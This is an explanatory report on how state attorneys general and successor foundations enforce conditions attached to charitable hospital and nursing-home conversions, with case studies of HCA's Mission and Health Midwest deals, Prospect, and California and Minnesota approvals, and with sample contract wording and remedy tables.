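# Enforcing the conditions on charitable conversions after the deal closes

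## What the conditions are and who can enforce them

A charitable conversion is a transaction that moves a charity's business or assets to new ownership or control, usually for-profit. In the United States, the charity is most often a nonprofit hospital, nursing home or health insurer, but the AI developer OpenAI also went through a conversion in October 2025. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, reviews many of these transactions and often allows them subject to conditions, which are obligations attached to the state's approval or to its decision not to oppose the conversion. For example, the buyer may agree to keep the emergency department open for ten years or to treat a set share of poor patients. These obligations take effect at closing, the day the assets change hands, after the state has already given its consent.

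### Why the state has a say

A charity has no owners. Its directors control its assets but cannot keep them, and the law permanently ties those assets to the charity's purpose. The directors may sell a hospital, but the proceeds must still be used for charity. In a conversion, the buyer therefore gets the business, and the value usually goes to a successor foundation, a charity that holds the sale proceeds or shares. When the for-profit chain HCA Healthcare bought Mission Health, a nonprofit system based in Asheville, North Carolina, in 2019, the proceeds went to a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust. The state's lawyers checked that HCA had paid a fair market price, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023).

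Although a fair price protects the charity's money, it does little for someone who needs a cancer doctor in Asheville, because a foundation can make grants but cannot run the hospital it used to own. Conditions on the sale are meant to keep that kind of care available.

American charity law gives this work to the attorney general because nobody else is well placed to do it. Shareholders can sue a company's directors, but a charity serves an indefinite public, such as next year's patients, and no single member of that public has an obvious claim to speak for the rest.

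A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, or refusal, and the effect of a refusal depends on the state. Under section 5914 of California's *Corporations Code*, a nonprofit that runs a health facility must get the attorney general's written consent before it agrees to sell, so withholding consent blocks the deal. North Carolina's attorney general had less power in the Mission sale. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Works for Quality Health Care* describes him as having "limited authority", and in January 2019 he issued a letter of non-objection. An attorney general in that position who opposes a deal has to object and, if the parties proceed anyway, ask a court to stop them.

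### The usual conditions

The most familiar conditions are promises to keep services open. HCA first offered to maintain Mission's facilities and important services until 2024. Attorney General Josh Stein agreed not to object only if HCA extended that commitment to 2029, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Steins Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023). He also got a better list of the services to be maintained. In the draft contract, the schedule for each regional hospital consisted of the words "Acute Medicine Services", and the department's comparison of the terms describes the final version as much more specific. The list matters at least as much as the date because an owner can cut a hospital's services for years without closing it.

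Charity care is free or discounted treatment for patients who cannot pay. States write this condition as either a dollar minimum or an eligibility rule. Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG conditionally approves sale of 2 California hospitals to AHMC Healthcare* reports that when AHMC bought Seton Medical Center and Seton Coastside, south of San Francisco, for $40 million, California required more than $1 million of charity care in the next six fiscal years. The Source on Healthcare's *California Attorney General Conditionally Approves Merger of Dignity Health* reports an eligibility rule in the merger that created CommonSpirit Health. Former Dignity Health hospitals had to give a full discount to patients with incomes up to 250% of the federal poverty limit. An enforcer can check a dollar minimum against the hospital's accounts. An eligibility rule follows need more closely, but the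 enforcer has to check how the hospital billed individual patients.

Capital spending conditions oblige the buyer to invest in buildings and equipment. Prime Healthcare's purchase of St. Francis Medical Center in Lynwood, California, included a $47 million commitment to capital improvements. Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG conditionally approves sale of nonprofit hospital to Prime Healthcare* lists that sum as part of the $350 million price. About 13% of the price was therefore a promise to spend money later on Prime's own property, and a buyer that spends less than it promised effectively pays less for the hospital.

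Limits on debt and dividends try to keep the owner solvent enough to perform everything else. The example here is a California decision of May 2026 on a small nursing and retirement home in Selma, in the Central Valley. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Proposed Sale and Transfer of Control and Governance of Bethel Lutheran Home* (2026), the buyer and its affiliates may not, for ten years, load the home with debt that would be likely to materially impair its finances or that leads to cuts in direct-care staff. Dividends are only one way to take money out of a facility. Rent and fees paid to sister companies work just as well, and a condition that limits dividends alone leaves those routes open. (The best-known case of owners taking money out is Prospect Medical Holdings, a hospital chain.)

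Governance conditions give someone other than the buyer a formal role. Stein set a requirement for the membership of Dogwood's board, which governs the foundation but has no control over HCA. At Bethel, the buyer must consult a community advisory board of residents every quarter. Neither arrangement gives the public a vote inside the company that runs the facility, as stronger governance conditions do.

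Reporting conditions help the attorney general monitor compliance with the other conditions. Bethel's new owners must send the attorney general an annual compliance report for ten years, certify that it is true, and disclose any known breach within thirty days.

### A current example: St. Elizabeth Care Center

On 2 October 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conditionally approved the sale of a 52-bed nonprofit nursing home in North Hollywood. The seller was Providence, a Catholic health system, and the buyers were affiliates of The Ensign Group, a publicly traded for-profit company, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Conditionally Approves Sale of St. Elizabeth Care Center* (2026) announced. The conditions last between seven and ten years. According to MyNewsLA.com's report, *AG Bonta Conditionally Approves Sale of North Hollywood Nursing Facility*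 (2026), the home must:

- stay in Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, and Medi-Cal, California's public insurance for people with low incomes
- reserve at least 30% of its beds for Medi-Cal patients
- keep enough direct-care staff and employ a full-time licensed administrator
- transfer and discharge residents safely, and give them adequate living space
- limit rent increases, payments to affiliated companies and risky debt, with the attorney general's approval needed for any rent increase above 2.5%
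- answer to a monitor whom the attorney general appoints.

Much of this list comes from an expert study that the attorney general commissioned before deciding. For *Health Care Impact Statement*, Farrell (2026) visited the home, reviewed its inspection record and analyzed the deal's costs. State inspectors had cited the home in February 2026 over an unsafe discharge, which presumably led to the condition on discharges. The rent condition reflects how much the sale would raise the home's rent. Providence owned the building, and the home's lease and rental costs in 2024 came to $1,000. After the sale, the home would owe another $725,616 a year to a real estate subsidiary of Ensign itself.

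That works out at roughly $1,160 per bed per month. A cap on increases does not limit the starting rent. For Bethel, the attorney general set a separate condition on the starting rent, requiring either an independent appraisal or a rent of no more than $900 per nursing bed per month (though land is presumably cheaper in Selma than in Los Angeles). The worry about rent may be overdone. Farrell also found that the average lease cost at 17 California homes Ensign had acquired in early 2023 was lower in 2024 than in 2019, under earlier owners. Unlike St. Elizabeth, however, those homes were already paying substantial rent.

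Whether the home meets the Medi-Cal condition depends on how the state counts. From 2022 to 2024 the home filled about 80% of its beds, and Medi-Cal covered 40% of the residents, or about sixteen or seventeen people. Thirty percent of 52 beds is also about sixteen, so the condition appears meant to keep the number of Medi-Cal residents steady. By May 2026, though, with Ensign already managing the home, 73% of its 48 residents were short-stay patients on Medicare or Medicare Advantage plans. That left thirteen residents with any other kind of payment. If the state counts actual patients, as it does at Bethel, where the percentage is a share of patient days, then the home was below the required level on the day Farrell visited. If "reserve" only means holding beds available, the home may have complied. Farrell had recommended an average Medi-Cal occupancy of 30% to 40% for at least five to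 seven years. Bonta chose the lower percentage but a longer period.

### Who can enforce after closing

The attorney general is the primary enforcer of the conditions. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 651* (2017) expressly gives that state's attorney general the power to sue over them. In North Carolina, Attorney General Stein had to negotiate the right to enforce HCA's commitments as part of the 2019 deal. Those commitments are in the asset purchase agreement, the sale contract between the charity and the buyer.

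A successor foundation may also hold the right to enforce, and in the Mission case the two rights are hard to separate. On 31 October 2023 Stein wrote to Dogwood that he believed HCA had breached the agreement by failing to continue cancer, emergency and trauma services. He reserved the right to take legal action if the breach lasted another forty days. On 14 December he sued, and the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2023) describes him as acting "on behalf of and in the name of Dogwood Health Trust". A foundation like Dogwood has money and a contract, which most people affected by the sale lack, but it may not want to spend years suing the region's main hospital owner when its ordinary work is making grants.

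The seller also signed the contract, but sellers tend to shut down after the sale. Mission Health, for example, renamed itself ANC Healthcare and began winding down. A seller that still operates elsewhere, such as Providence, could in principle sue over a facility it has left, but it has little reason to.

Regulators can enforce conditions of their own. A health department controls a facility's license, and an insurance commissioner has similar powers over an insurer. The Rhode Island Department of Health's *Decision with Conditions* (2023) used licensing law to attach conditions to changes of control at several nursing homes, whether or not the seller was a charity. However, revoking a license closes the facility the state wanted to keep open.

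Patients, staff and local governments usually cannot enforce the conditions, because they did not sign the contract and charity law leaves the public's claims to the attorney general. Exceptions include contracts that name an outsider as entitled to enforce them, but buyers have good reason to keep such clauses out. Buncombe County, where Asheville lies, tried to join Stein's suit. Waits in Mission's emergency department averaged 236 minutes, against 175 statewide, and the county said the delays had at times left it without a free ambulance. It also argued that the attorney general did not adequately represent its particular interests. The court refused to let it join, partly because the county was not a party to the purchase agreement, as WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024) reported. People in this position can still supply evidence, but they depend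 on an official to act on it. Bethel's residents, for example, may comment to the attorney general on the owner's annual reports, and the monitor there can take complaints.

### Leverage before closing, obligations after

All of this runs into one difficulty. The state's leverage is greatest before closing, and the obligations fall due afterwards.

Before closing, the attorney general has leverage over the buyer and seller because both want an approval that the office can withhold or delay. During the St. Elizabeth review, two research firms, Hunterbrook Media and Muddy Waters, published investigative reports in June 2026 on Ensign's business and regulatory practices, and the attorney general had Farrell write a supplement before making a decision. Some of the leverage was already gone by then, because Ensign had been managing the home since June 2025 with the health department's permission.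 After a sale closes, the attorney general has to persuade a monitor, an owner or a judge.

The attorney general's leverage is also limited while it lasts, because buyers can leave. California Healthline's *Suit Aims To Limit Calif. AG's Power Over Not-for-Profit Hospital Sales* reports that Prime Healthcare walked away from an earlier California purchase after Attorney General Kamala Harris set her conditions, then sued to overturn the review statute. Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence, Kaiser say conditions set by AG threaten partnership* reports that Kaiser said conditions on its hospital partnership with Providence in the High Desert would make the deal "impossible to go forward". Some of this is negotiating talk, but if an attorney general asks for too much and nobody buys a nursing home that is losing money, it may close. St. Elizabeth lost over $12.5 million between 2019 and 2024.

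Delay after closing favors the owner because the conditions expire. AHMC took over the two Seton hospitals on condition that it keep them open for at least five and a half years from 2020. By April 2024 the emergency department at Seton Coastside had closed, and the California Attorney General's Office went to court over that and over reduced services at Seton Medical Center. In North Carolina, the service promises from the Mission sale expire in 2029, and nearly five years passed between the sale and the lawsuit. *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital* (Sonmez, 2026) reported that a judge sent the case to trial in July 2026. The judge left the central questions open, including the meaning of "shall not discontinue" and "generally consistent" in the contract, according to McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*. In October HCA was disputing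 whether the state had authority to enforce the agreement at all (North Carolina Health News, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority*, 2026).

An enforcer has to settle the legal form of each condition, and the remedy for breaching it, before closing, while the buyer still needs approval. After closing, the enforcer has to check compliance over a long period, which goes badly if nobody has set a way to measure it. If the enforcer finds a breach, it has to prove it and get a remedy while the owner can still pay for one. If the owner goes bankrupt first, enforcement depends on whether the conditions bind the facility's next buyer. An owner who stays solvent will eventually ask the state to relax the conditions or wait for them to expire.

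## Choosing the legal form of a condition and the remedy for breach

A buyer can promise to keep an emergency department open for ten years in a state approval order, a sale contract, a court order or a deed to the land. Even if the words are identical, the form determines whom the promise binds, who can sue over it and what a judge can do about a breach. States and sellers choose among nine main forms, and often combine them:

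| Form | Whom it binds | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in a statutory approval | The companies that applied for approval | Attorney general, sometimes the health department | Breach of the condition | Compliance, corrective action, fines | The state has no such statute, or the fine is smaller than the saving |
| Covenant (a promise in the asset purchase agreement) | The buyer | The seller; a foundation or the attorney general if a document gives them the right | What the words mean, a breach and, for damages, a loss | Performance, damages, an accounting | The seller dissolves, or the words are vague |
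| Settlement or oversight agreement | Whoever signs it | Usually the attorney general | A breach, and sometimes the original case against the deal as well | Whatever the agreement or the underlying law allows | It has no remedy of its own |
| Consent decree (a settlement that a judge enters as a court order) | The named parties and those acting with them | The party that obtained it | Breach of a clear order | Further orders, punishment for contempt | The order is unclear, or the owner cannot pay |
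| Charter or bylaw provision | The corporation and its directors | Attorney general for a charity; usually shareholders for a company | An act the provision forbids | Cancellation of the act | Directors or owners amend it, or move the business to another company |
| Deed restriction (a recorded limit on how owners may use land) | Present and later owners of the land | Whoever the deed names | A forbidden use | An end to that use, sometimes return of the land | It cannot make anyone run a hospital |
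| Escrow (money a third party holds until agreed terms are met) | The depositor and the holder | Whoever claims the money | That the terms for payment are met | Payment of the sum | The sum is too small, or the holder releases it early |
| Parent guarantee | The buyer's parent company | Whoever holds the guaranteed promise | The buyer's breach | Performance or payment by the parent | The parent is broke too |
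| Stipulated penalty (a sum fixed in advance for a breach) | Whoever agrees to it | The other party | A breach, but no loss | Payment of the sum | A judge finds it punitive, or the owner prefers to pay |

A particular statute or contract can change most of these rules.

### Statutory conditions in Rhode Island

The attorney general can enforce a statutory condition without showing that anyone assigned it a contract right. Under Rhode Island's Hospital Conversions Act, the attorney general and the health department each review a hospital conversion and may attach conditions to their approval. Section 23-17.14-28(d)(4) lets either of them "seek immediate relief in the superior court to enforce any conditions of approval". Before the state can approve the deal, the buyer must also sign an agreement to pay the state's monitoring costs.

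Rhode Island Attorney General Peter Neronha used this power in November 2023 against Prospect Medical Holdings, which owned two hospitals in the state. *The Attorney General's Petition to Enforce Decision Under the Hospital Conversions Act* alleged breaches of eleven conditions he had set in 2021. Under one condition, if the hospitals' bills went more than 90 days unpaid, Prospect had to send enough money to fix the problem by the next quarterly measurement. A judge can decide from the accounts whether Prospect complied, without interpreting a phrase such as "generally consistent" in the Mission Hospital case.

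The fines were a weaker remedy. The Act allows a penalty of up to $2 million, and Neronha asked for that much per violation. Eleven maximum fines would total $22 million, while the two hospitals had more than $24 million in bills over 90 days late. Fines would also have taken money from Prospect when the state wanted it to spend more on its hospitals. Neronha's request for an order that Prospect immediately fund normal operations and pay the overdue bills was more useful.

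### Minnesota's 2026 agreements

Minnesota's attorney general has to negotiate for conditions because he lacks the power to set them, as Healthcare Value Hub's *Minnesota Address Consolidation and Promote Competition* notes. He can sue to block or unwind a deal that is unlawful or contrary to the public interest, according to his office's *Requirements for Certain Health Care Entity Transactions*. Attorney General Keith Ellison therefore promises not to sue in exchange for commitments from the buyer. He did this twice in 2026, both times with out-of-state nonprofit buyers.

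In August, Minnesota's attorney general signed a ten-year memorandum of understanding with Sanford Health, of South Dakota, and North Memorial Health, which has two hospitals in the Minneapolis suburbs. Sanford agreed to spend $500 million on expanding the Maple Grove hospital and $100 million on the Robbinsdale hospital. It also agreed to keep Robbinsdale's Level 1 trauma center and other listed core services for ten years, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Sanford Health, North Memorial Health enter into 10-year oversight agreement* (2026).

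The second agreement came in November, when California's Sutter Health was acquiring Allina Health, which has twelve hospital campuses in Minnesota and Wisconsin. Sutter committed to invest $2.15 billion over five years (Zurek 2026, *Ellison allows Allina-Sutter healthcare merger, with 10 years of oversight*). Allina must report to the attorney general for ten years, but the promise to maintain existing services covers only "at least five years". Allina may therefore be free to cut those services in the second half of the oversight period.

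Some of Sanford's terms are easy to check. It must put $25 million into Robbinsdale within three years and start construction at Maple Grove by the end of March 2027. The general promise on services is weaker than the announcement suggests. The announcement described a commitment not to make material reductions to service lines anywhere in Minnesota. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Sanford Health and North Memorial Health Transaction Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* defines a material reduction as one of more than 10% "without explanation". On that reading, Sanford could cut a service line by a third and comply by explaining why, unless it was one of Robbinsdale's protected services.

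Other promises are outside the memorandum. In a separate letter that accompanied it, Sanford Health and North Memorial Health (2026) said they intended to give $15 million to rural health care and keep an office in the Twin Cities. The *Sanford Health* summary from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office describes these commitments as made "outside of the regulatory review". An attorney general would probably struggle to sue over them.

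The main weakness is the remedy. Ellison agreed not to take legal action while Sanford complies, and his office's published summaries mention no fixed payment for a missed commitment. The state might be able to sue on the memorandum as a contract. Otherwise it would have to bring the case it declined to file in 2026, against two health systems that would by then have spent years combining their staff, debts and computer systems. A judge would be unlikely to undo the combination over a late building project.

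A States Newsroom commentary published before the Allina agreement urged Ellison to reject that deal rather than settle for conditions, noting that Sutter had already settled two lawsuits over anticompetitive practices. But Allina had reported nearly $1 billion in operating losses over five years, and the two systems warned of further closures if they could not merge.

In 2005 the Minnesota attorney general's office began using an agreement of this kind, the Hospital Agreement, to govern billing and debt collection. When Hutchinson Hospital withdrew favorable payment terms from many patients, a settlement required it to restore them, and the hospital forgave $184,000 of medical debt, according to the office's *Attorney General Ellison protects Minnesotans from unfair billing and collections* (2022).

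Ellison later found that Mayo Clinic's debt collection had violated the agreement. Mayo denied any violation and settled without paying restitution or a penalty, its spokeswoman said in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Mayo Clinic settles with Minnesota AG over charity care, medical debt limits*. Even so, Mayo devoted its highest share of operating expenses in more than five years to charity care in 2024, according to Radio Mankato's *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Mayo Clinic over charity care*. An agreement with mild sanctions can evidently change the behavior of a rich nonprofit that cares about its reputation, but a struggling owner may have less to lose.

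### Court orders, charters, deeds and money

A consent decree fixes part of the problem with an oversight agreement because, once a judge has entered the settlement as an order, the attorney general only has to prove a breach of that order, not the original case against the deal. Law360's *Court OKs Antitrust Deal Over Allegheny Health's Expansion* reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania approved a settlement between the state's attorney general and Allegheny Health Network over its purchase of a competing hospital system. A decree has to be precise, because judges do not punish people for breaching an order that they could reasonably have read another way. A judge can also relax a decree when circumstances change.

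Charter and bylaw provisions set the company's internal rules, so they suit conditions about who decides, such as a requirement that a certain committee approve the closure of a hospital. They are a poor place for a spending promise because whoever controls the company can usually amend them. A drafter can require the attorney general's consent to any amendment. The drafter should also check that the provision covers subsidiaries, since they often hold the hospital's license and assets.

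Deed restrictions bind later buyers of the land, who never signed the sale contract. A restriction to hospital use can stop an owner from closing a hospital to build apartments, but the owner can still leave the building empty. Foreclosure on an earlier mortgage may also wipe out the restriction, so the state should record the restriction before any new loan is made.

Escrows and guarantees help an enforcer collect. Buyers often make their promises through a new company that owns little besides the hospital, so a guarantee from the parent company is very valuable, and it costs the state nothing. An escrow is even better because the owner no longer holds the money, but it ties up cash the hospital might need.

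With a stipulated penalty, the enforcer does not have to prove how much harm a breach caused. But in a contract, the sum must be a reasonable forecast of that harm, and American courts will not enforce one whose main purpose is to frighten the other side into performing. A statutory fine does not have to pass that test.

### From suspected breach to judgment

Enforcement usually starts with a demand for documents, because the owner holds the accounts, contracts and staffing records that would prove a breach. Neronha's conditions required Prospect to provide any information he requested. When Prospect arranged a $375 million refinancing with its main creditor, he asked for the terms. Prospect attested that the deal did not encumber its Rhode Island property, but by November he still had no copy of the agreement. Prospect's failure to provide it was itself a breach, and was much easier to prove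 than any breach the agreement might have revealed.

The enforcer then sends a notice that identifies the condition, the facts and the date by which the owner must fix the breach. The time allowed is called the cure period, and in the Mission case it was forty days. A cure period makes sense for an overdue bill but much less sense for a closed maternity ward, because the nurses may have found other jobs before it ends. For services, the contract should require the owner to give notice before a closure and to keep the service running during any dispute.

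Owners often ask for more time at this stage. On 3 November 2023 Prospect asked Neronha to waive the condition on unpaid bills until the end of March 2024. He sued five days later. His office had been demanding compliance since the spring, when the overdue bills came to more than $11 million, and by the time he sued they had more than doubled. Informal pressure had worked on earlier breaches, so his delay in suing was understandable, but an enforcer needs to have a date in mind for ending negotiations.

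After filing suit, the enforcer can ask for an interim order to prevent further damage before trial. A plaintiff usually has to show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later. Legislatures can relax this test. Minnesota's statute on conversions of nonprofit health coverage entities, as reproduced by FindLaw, excuses the attorney general from proving irreparable harm. Elsewhere, a buyer can acknowledge in the contract that closing a service would cause such harm, although the judge does not have to agree.

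A full trial and appeal can outlast the condition. One solution is a clause that extends the term by the length of any breach.

### What a court can order

An injunction orders someone to do something or to stop doing it. Specific performance is an order to carry out a contract, and judges may refuse it if a payment would serve as well. Anyone who disobeys either order risks contempt, which can mean daily fines or, rarely, jail. But inability to comply is a defense to civil contempt, and an owner with no money will raise it.

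Damages compensate a plaintiff for its loss, so they are an awkward remedy when an attorney general sues. The state may have lost nothing itself, and a town's loss when its maternity ward closes is hard to value. A contract can help by making the community's losses recoverable. An accounting, which is a court-supervised examination of the books, is useful when the breach depends on the owner's own figures. Civil penalties require a statute and normally go to the state, so patients do not benefit directly.

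In a receivership, a judge appoints an outsider to take control of the business or its property. This is the strongest remedy against an owner who is stripping a hospital of its assets or refusing to run it properly. But the receiver still has to meet the payroll, and a hospital that was losing money under its owner will probably continue to lose money.

### Ordering a hospital to stay open

Judges dislike ordering anyone to run a business, particularly at a loss. In the English case *Co-operative Insurance Society v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket closed even though its lease required it to keep trading until 2014. The House of Lords refused to order the tenant to reopen and left the landlord to claim damages. The judges worried that an order would lead to repeated hearings over whether the tenant was complying, and that it might cost the tenant far more than the closure cost the landlord.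 The decision does not bind American courts, but they have similar worries.

A hospital would be even harder to supervise. The judge might have to decide whether an emergency department with no surgeon on call counts as open, or how many nurses it needs on a Sunday night. An order to stay open also may not keep patients safe. After a local nonprofit sued, Prospect agreed to keep the emergency department running at Delaware County Memorial Hospital in Pennsylvania. The state health department then had to close it in November 2022 because it was seriously understaffed.

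A judge can order the owner to pay what running the hospital would cost, instead of ordering it to run the hospital, and a new operator or a receiver can do the work. Judges are used to ordering payments, which take little supervision. St. Elizabeth Care Center, the North Hollywood nursing home, lost about $2.1 million a year from 2019 to 2024. If a buyer of a home like that wanted to leave five years early, a contract could require it to pay about $10 million to whoever took over. The buyer would then have much less reason to leave, because closing would no longer save it money.

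This works only if the owner can pay and someone else is willing to take over. Allina, a large system, expected to lose more than $150 million in 2026. An escrow of $80 million, the amount Rhode Island required in the Prospect approval, would cover losses of that size for only about six months. The owner's bankruptcy would make any payment harder to collect. For this to work, the state therefore has to get an escrow or a guarantee before closing, and somebody has to estimate the losses realistically.

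### Health Midwest and the $450 million promise

The Health Midwest case shows that a well-designed remedy can recover a lot of money, but that vague wording can be costly. In November 2002 Health Midwest, a nonprofit that owned hospitals around Kansas City, agreed to sell nine of them for $1.125 billion to HCA, which later bought Mission Health. The contract required HCA to "spend or commit to spend" $300 million in capital expenditures within two years of closing and $50 million in each of the next three years, for a total of $450 million. If HCA fell short in any period, it had to pay the shortfall to the seller. The Missouri Court of Appeals describes these terms in *Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, Missouri v. HM Acquisition* (2017).

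The attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas wanted a say over the proceeds, and Health Midwest sued to stop them. Under the Missouri settlement, Health Midwest created the Health Care Foundation of Greater Kansas City, which would receive 80% of the net proceeds. Missouri's attorney general reserved the right to enforce HCA's promises, but the foundation eventually sued instead, in October 2009.

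The two sides disagreed over what spending counted towards the $450 million. HCA had built two new hospitals, in Lee's Summit and Independence, and closed three of the old ones. It counted the cost of the new buildings, but the foundation argued that HCA had promised to improve the hospitals it bought. HCA also counted money that, according to its annual reports, it only intended to spend on new hospitals.

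In 2013, after more than two weeks of hearings, the trial judge agreed with the foundation on both points. He put the shortfall at at least about $162 million and appointed a special master, an expert who examines evidence for the court, to supervise an accounting. During the accounting, HCA accepted the arithmetic for another $77.5 million of shortfalls but still disputed the legal rulings behind that figure. With interest and legal costs, the judgment in December 2015 came to almost $434 million.

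HCA appealed, arguing first that the foundation had no right to sue. The question was closer than it should have been, because the agreement that brought the foundation into the contract stated that it was taking on the seller's obligations, not receiving an assignment of the seller's rights. The foundation won on this point because another paragraph allowed "each party" to seek specific performance.

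HCA won on whether the new hospitals counted as capital expenditures. The contract measured capital expenditures by HCA's own accounting policies, and ordinary accounting rules treat a new building as a capital expenditure. The contract also mentioned the construction of new facilities, which could not "materially detract" from necessary work on the old ones. The clause's heading, "Capital Improvements", might have helped the foundation, but another clause said that headings had no legal effect.

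But HCA lost on timing. A plan in an annual report did not count as a commitment to spend, so even with credit for the new buildings, HCA had reached only about $134 million of the $300 million due in the first two years. It had spent more than $450 million by the end of the fifth year, and it argued that charging it for the early shortfall was an unenforceable penalty. The court rejected that argument because it treated spending on schedule as part of the price HCA had agreed to pay for the hospitals, and the shortfall as an unpaid part of that price.

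| | Trial judgment, 2015 | After appeal, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in capital spending | $239.4 million | $165.7 million |
| Interest before judgment | $167.1 million | none |
| Legal fees and costs | $27.2 million (with interest) | $22.3 million |
| Total | $433.7 million | $188.1 million |

The foundation lost prejudgment interest because the contract was so hard to apply that nobody could readily have worked out the sum due when it sued. At Missouri's rate of 9%, simple interest on $165.7 million from the filing of the suit to the judgment would have been about $92 million. HCA in effect had free use of the money during that period.

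Two weeks after the ruling, the parties settled for $160 million, according to KCUR's *Kansas City Health Care Foundation, HCA Settle Litigation For $160 Million* (2017). HCA would by then have owed about $207 million, including interest since the judgment, so the foundation gave up a little under a quarter of what it was owed, presumably to avoid another appeal.

The recovery was still large, especially since the trial judge had found that the old hospitals had not gone without any necessary improvements. The foundation was in effect being compensated for delay. The money came nearly fourteen years after closing and went into the foundation's assets to support grants for things like healthy eating and dental care. That helped the foundation's work, but the promise had not produced the better hospital wards that some people may have expected by 2005.

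The foundation recovered far less for the charity care promise. HCA had agreed to provide at least as much charity care as Health Midwest had before the sale, reportedly $65 million a year, and the judge found in 2013 that it had not done so, according to Relias Media's *HCA must pay $162 million for charity care problems*. (The $162 million was for the capital shortfall.) HCA settled the charity care claim for $15 million. The size of the charity care shortfall is unclear, so that amount may have been fair. But the contract required automatic payment only for shortfalls in capital spending, which probably weakened the foundation's bargaining position.

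### Wording that would have avoided the dispute

One sentence about new hospitals would have removed the largest issue in the case. The parties could have chosen either answer, or a cap. A better capital clause might read:

> Within two years of closing, the Buyer will spend at least $300 million on capital improvements to the hospitals listed in Schedule A. Up to $100 million spent on replacement hospitals in the same county also counts. Spending counts when the Buyer has paid the money, or has signed a contract with an unrelated supplier that fixes the amount and requires payment within twelve months. An independent auditor whom the Foundation selects will certify the total within 90 days of the end of the period. As part of the purchase price, the Buyer will pay any shortfall to the Foundation within 30 days of the certificate, with simple interest at 9% a year from the end of the period.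 The Foundation and the Attorney General may each enforce this clause.

The $100 million is only an example. The definition of a commitment would have ruled out HCA's argument about its annual reports, and the auditor would have produced a definite sum in 2005, when HCA still had time to speed up its building program. The last sentence would have prevented the dispute over the foundation's right to sue. The clause treats the shortfall as part of the price, following the reasoning that persuaded the appeals court, although a court in another state might still consider it a penalty.

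The parties would also have to decide whether a buyer that spends late should owe as much as one that never spends. Under the Health Midwest contract, HCA owed the full early shortfall even though it later spent the money. That is harsh, and a buyer with good lawyers will ask to pay only interest if it catches up. The state could reasonably agree to this for a building project that is a few months late. If it agrees to this for every delay, the buyer gets a cheap loan and has little reason to hurry.

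The charity care commitment should have been indexed to prices. Before the sale, the head of a competing hospital warned that it did not account for medical inflation, KFF Health News reported at the time. After ten years of 5% annual inflation, $65 million would buy care that originally cost about $40 million. The clause should raise the minimum each year in line with a named price index. It should also value care at what it costs the hospital to provide, because a hospital that uses its list prices can meet a dollar target by raising them.

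## Checking compliance: monitors, reports and measurable tests

An enforcer cannot use any of these remedies until it knows about a breach. To find out, the state can make the owner report on its own compliance, let a successor foundation hire an independent monitor, or have the attorney general appoint one.

### Who does the checking

Self-reporting costs the state the least. For the two Seton hospitals, Chan (2020), in *Verity Sale of Seton Medical Center and Seton Coastside to AHMC Healthcare*, required AHMC to report to California's attorney general on every condition for six fiscal years. The chairman of AHMC's board had to certify each report. A local board, whose members included hospital doctors and a county appointee, had to approve it or attach its concerns. AHMC also had to include financial figures that a state agency had audited, and to hand over whatever else the attorney general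 reasonably needed. (One sentence gives part of this duty to Prime Healthcare, which was not buying the Seton hospitals. Somebody presumably copied it from another deal, and AHMC could argue that it owes nothing under that sentence.)

Self-reporting is weak because owners interpret their own promises generously. HCA's 2024 annual report on Mission Hospital in Asheville covered a year in which federal inspectors had found patients in danger. Mountain Xpress reported that HCA's spokeswoman said the report documented that Mission had met or exceeded its commitments. A local news outlet got the report through a public records request because the monitor's website was down.

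Mission also has an independent monitor, and Affiliated Monitors' *Monitoring Report For Fifth Annual Compliance Review Cycle* (2024) describes the arrangement. Dogwood Health Trust, the successor foundation, chooses and pays the monitor, but HCA and the attorney general must both consent to the choice, which gives HCA a veto over who monitors it. One key member of the monitor's team must have at least twelve years of hospital management experience and must never have worked for HCA or Mission. This requirement provides some expertise in running hospitals, but not necessarily in nursing or emergency medicine.

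HCA must send in its annual report by 30 April. Dogwood then has 90 days to tell the attorney general which possible breaches it intends to raise. The attorney general has 30 days to respond, according to Business North Carolina, and formal notice has to reach HCA by late October. If HCA stopped a service in January 2025, the notice might not arrive until October 2026, almost 22 months later. The notice only starts a discussion, and if that fails, Dogwood or the attorney general has to sue.

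A monitor who reports to the attorney general, like the one at St. Elizabeth, isn't subject to the owner's veto, and the attorney general can sue. Rhode Island makes the buyer pay for monitoring, which eases the strain on the office's budget. But an attorney general's office has many other duties, and its interest may not last beyond the next election. Dogwood, by contrast, serves a single region and has close to $2 billion in assets. A smaller foundation might not be able to afford a proper monitor.

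### A charity care test with numbers

Charity care is easier to monitor than most services because a condition can set a minimum dollar amount. At the Seton hospitals, AHMC had to provide charity care costing at least $1,055,863 a year. The minimum rises with consumer prices in the San Francisco area and never falls. If AHMC provides less, it must pay the difference within six months of the end of the fiscal year to tax-exempt organizations that treat people in the hospitals' service area. Its compliance report is due four months after the year ends, so the attorney general has about two months to check the figure before the payment is due.

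The decision states the minimum but doesn't explain how it was derived. The natural starting point is what the hospital spent on charity care before the sale. Suppose a hypothetical hospital, Millbrook, is sold at the end of 2025. Its charity care cost $3.0 million in 2021, $2.8 million in 2022, $2.4 million in 2023, $1.8 million in 2024 and $1.5 million in 2025. In 2028 the new owner provides care that costs $1.7 million. The minimum rises with inflation, which is 3% a year, and has gone up twice by then.

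| Years averaged to set the minimum | Minimum in 2026 | Minimum in 2028 | Owner pays for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2025 | $2.30 million | $2.44 million | $740,000 |
| 2023 to 2025 | $1.90 million | $2.02 million | $316,000 |
| 2025 only | $1.50 million | $1.59 million | nothing |

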